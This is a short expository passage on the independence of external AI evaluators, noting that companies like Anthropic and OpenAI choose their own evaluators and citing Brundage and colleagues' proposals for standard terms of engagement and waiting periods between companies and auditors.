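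Whether an evaluator is paid may matter less than who chooses it. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, and an evaluator that displeases the company could lose access at the next renewal even if it was never paid. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the companies and the auditors.
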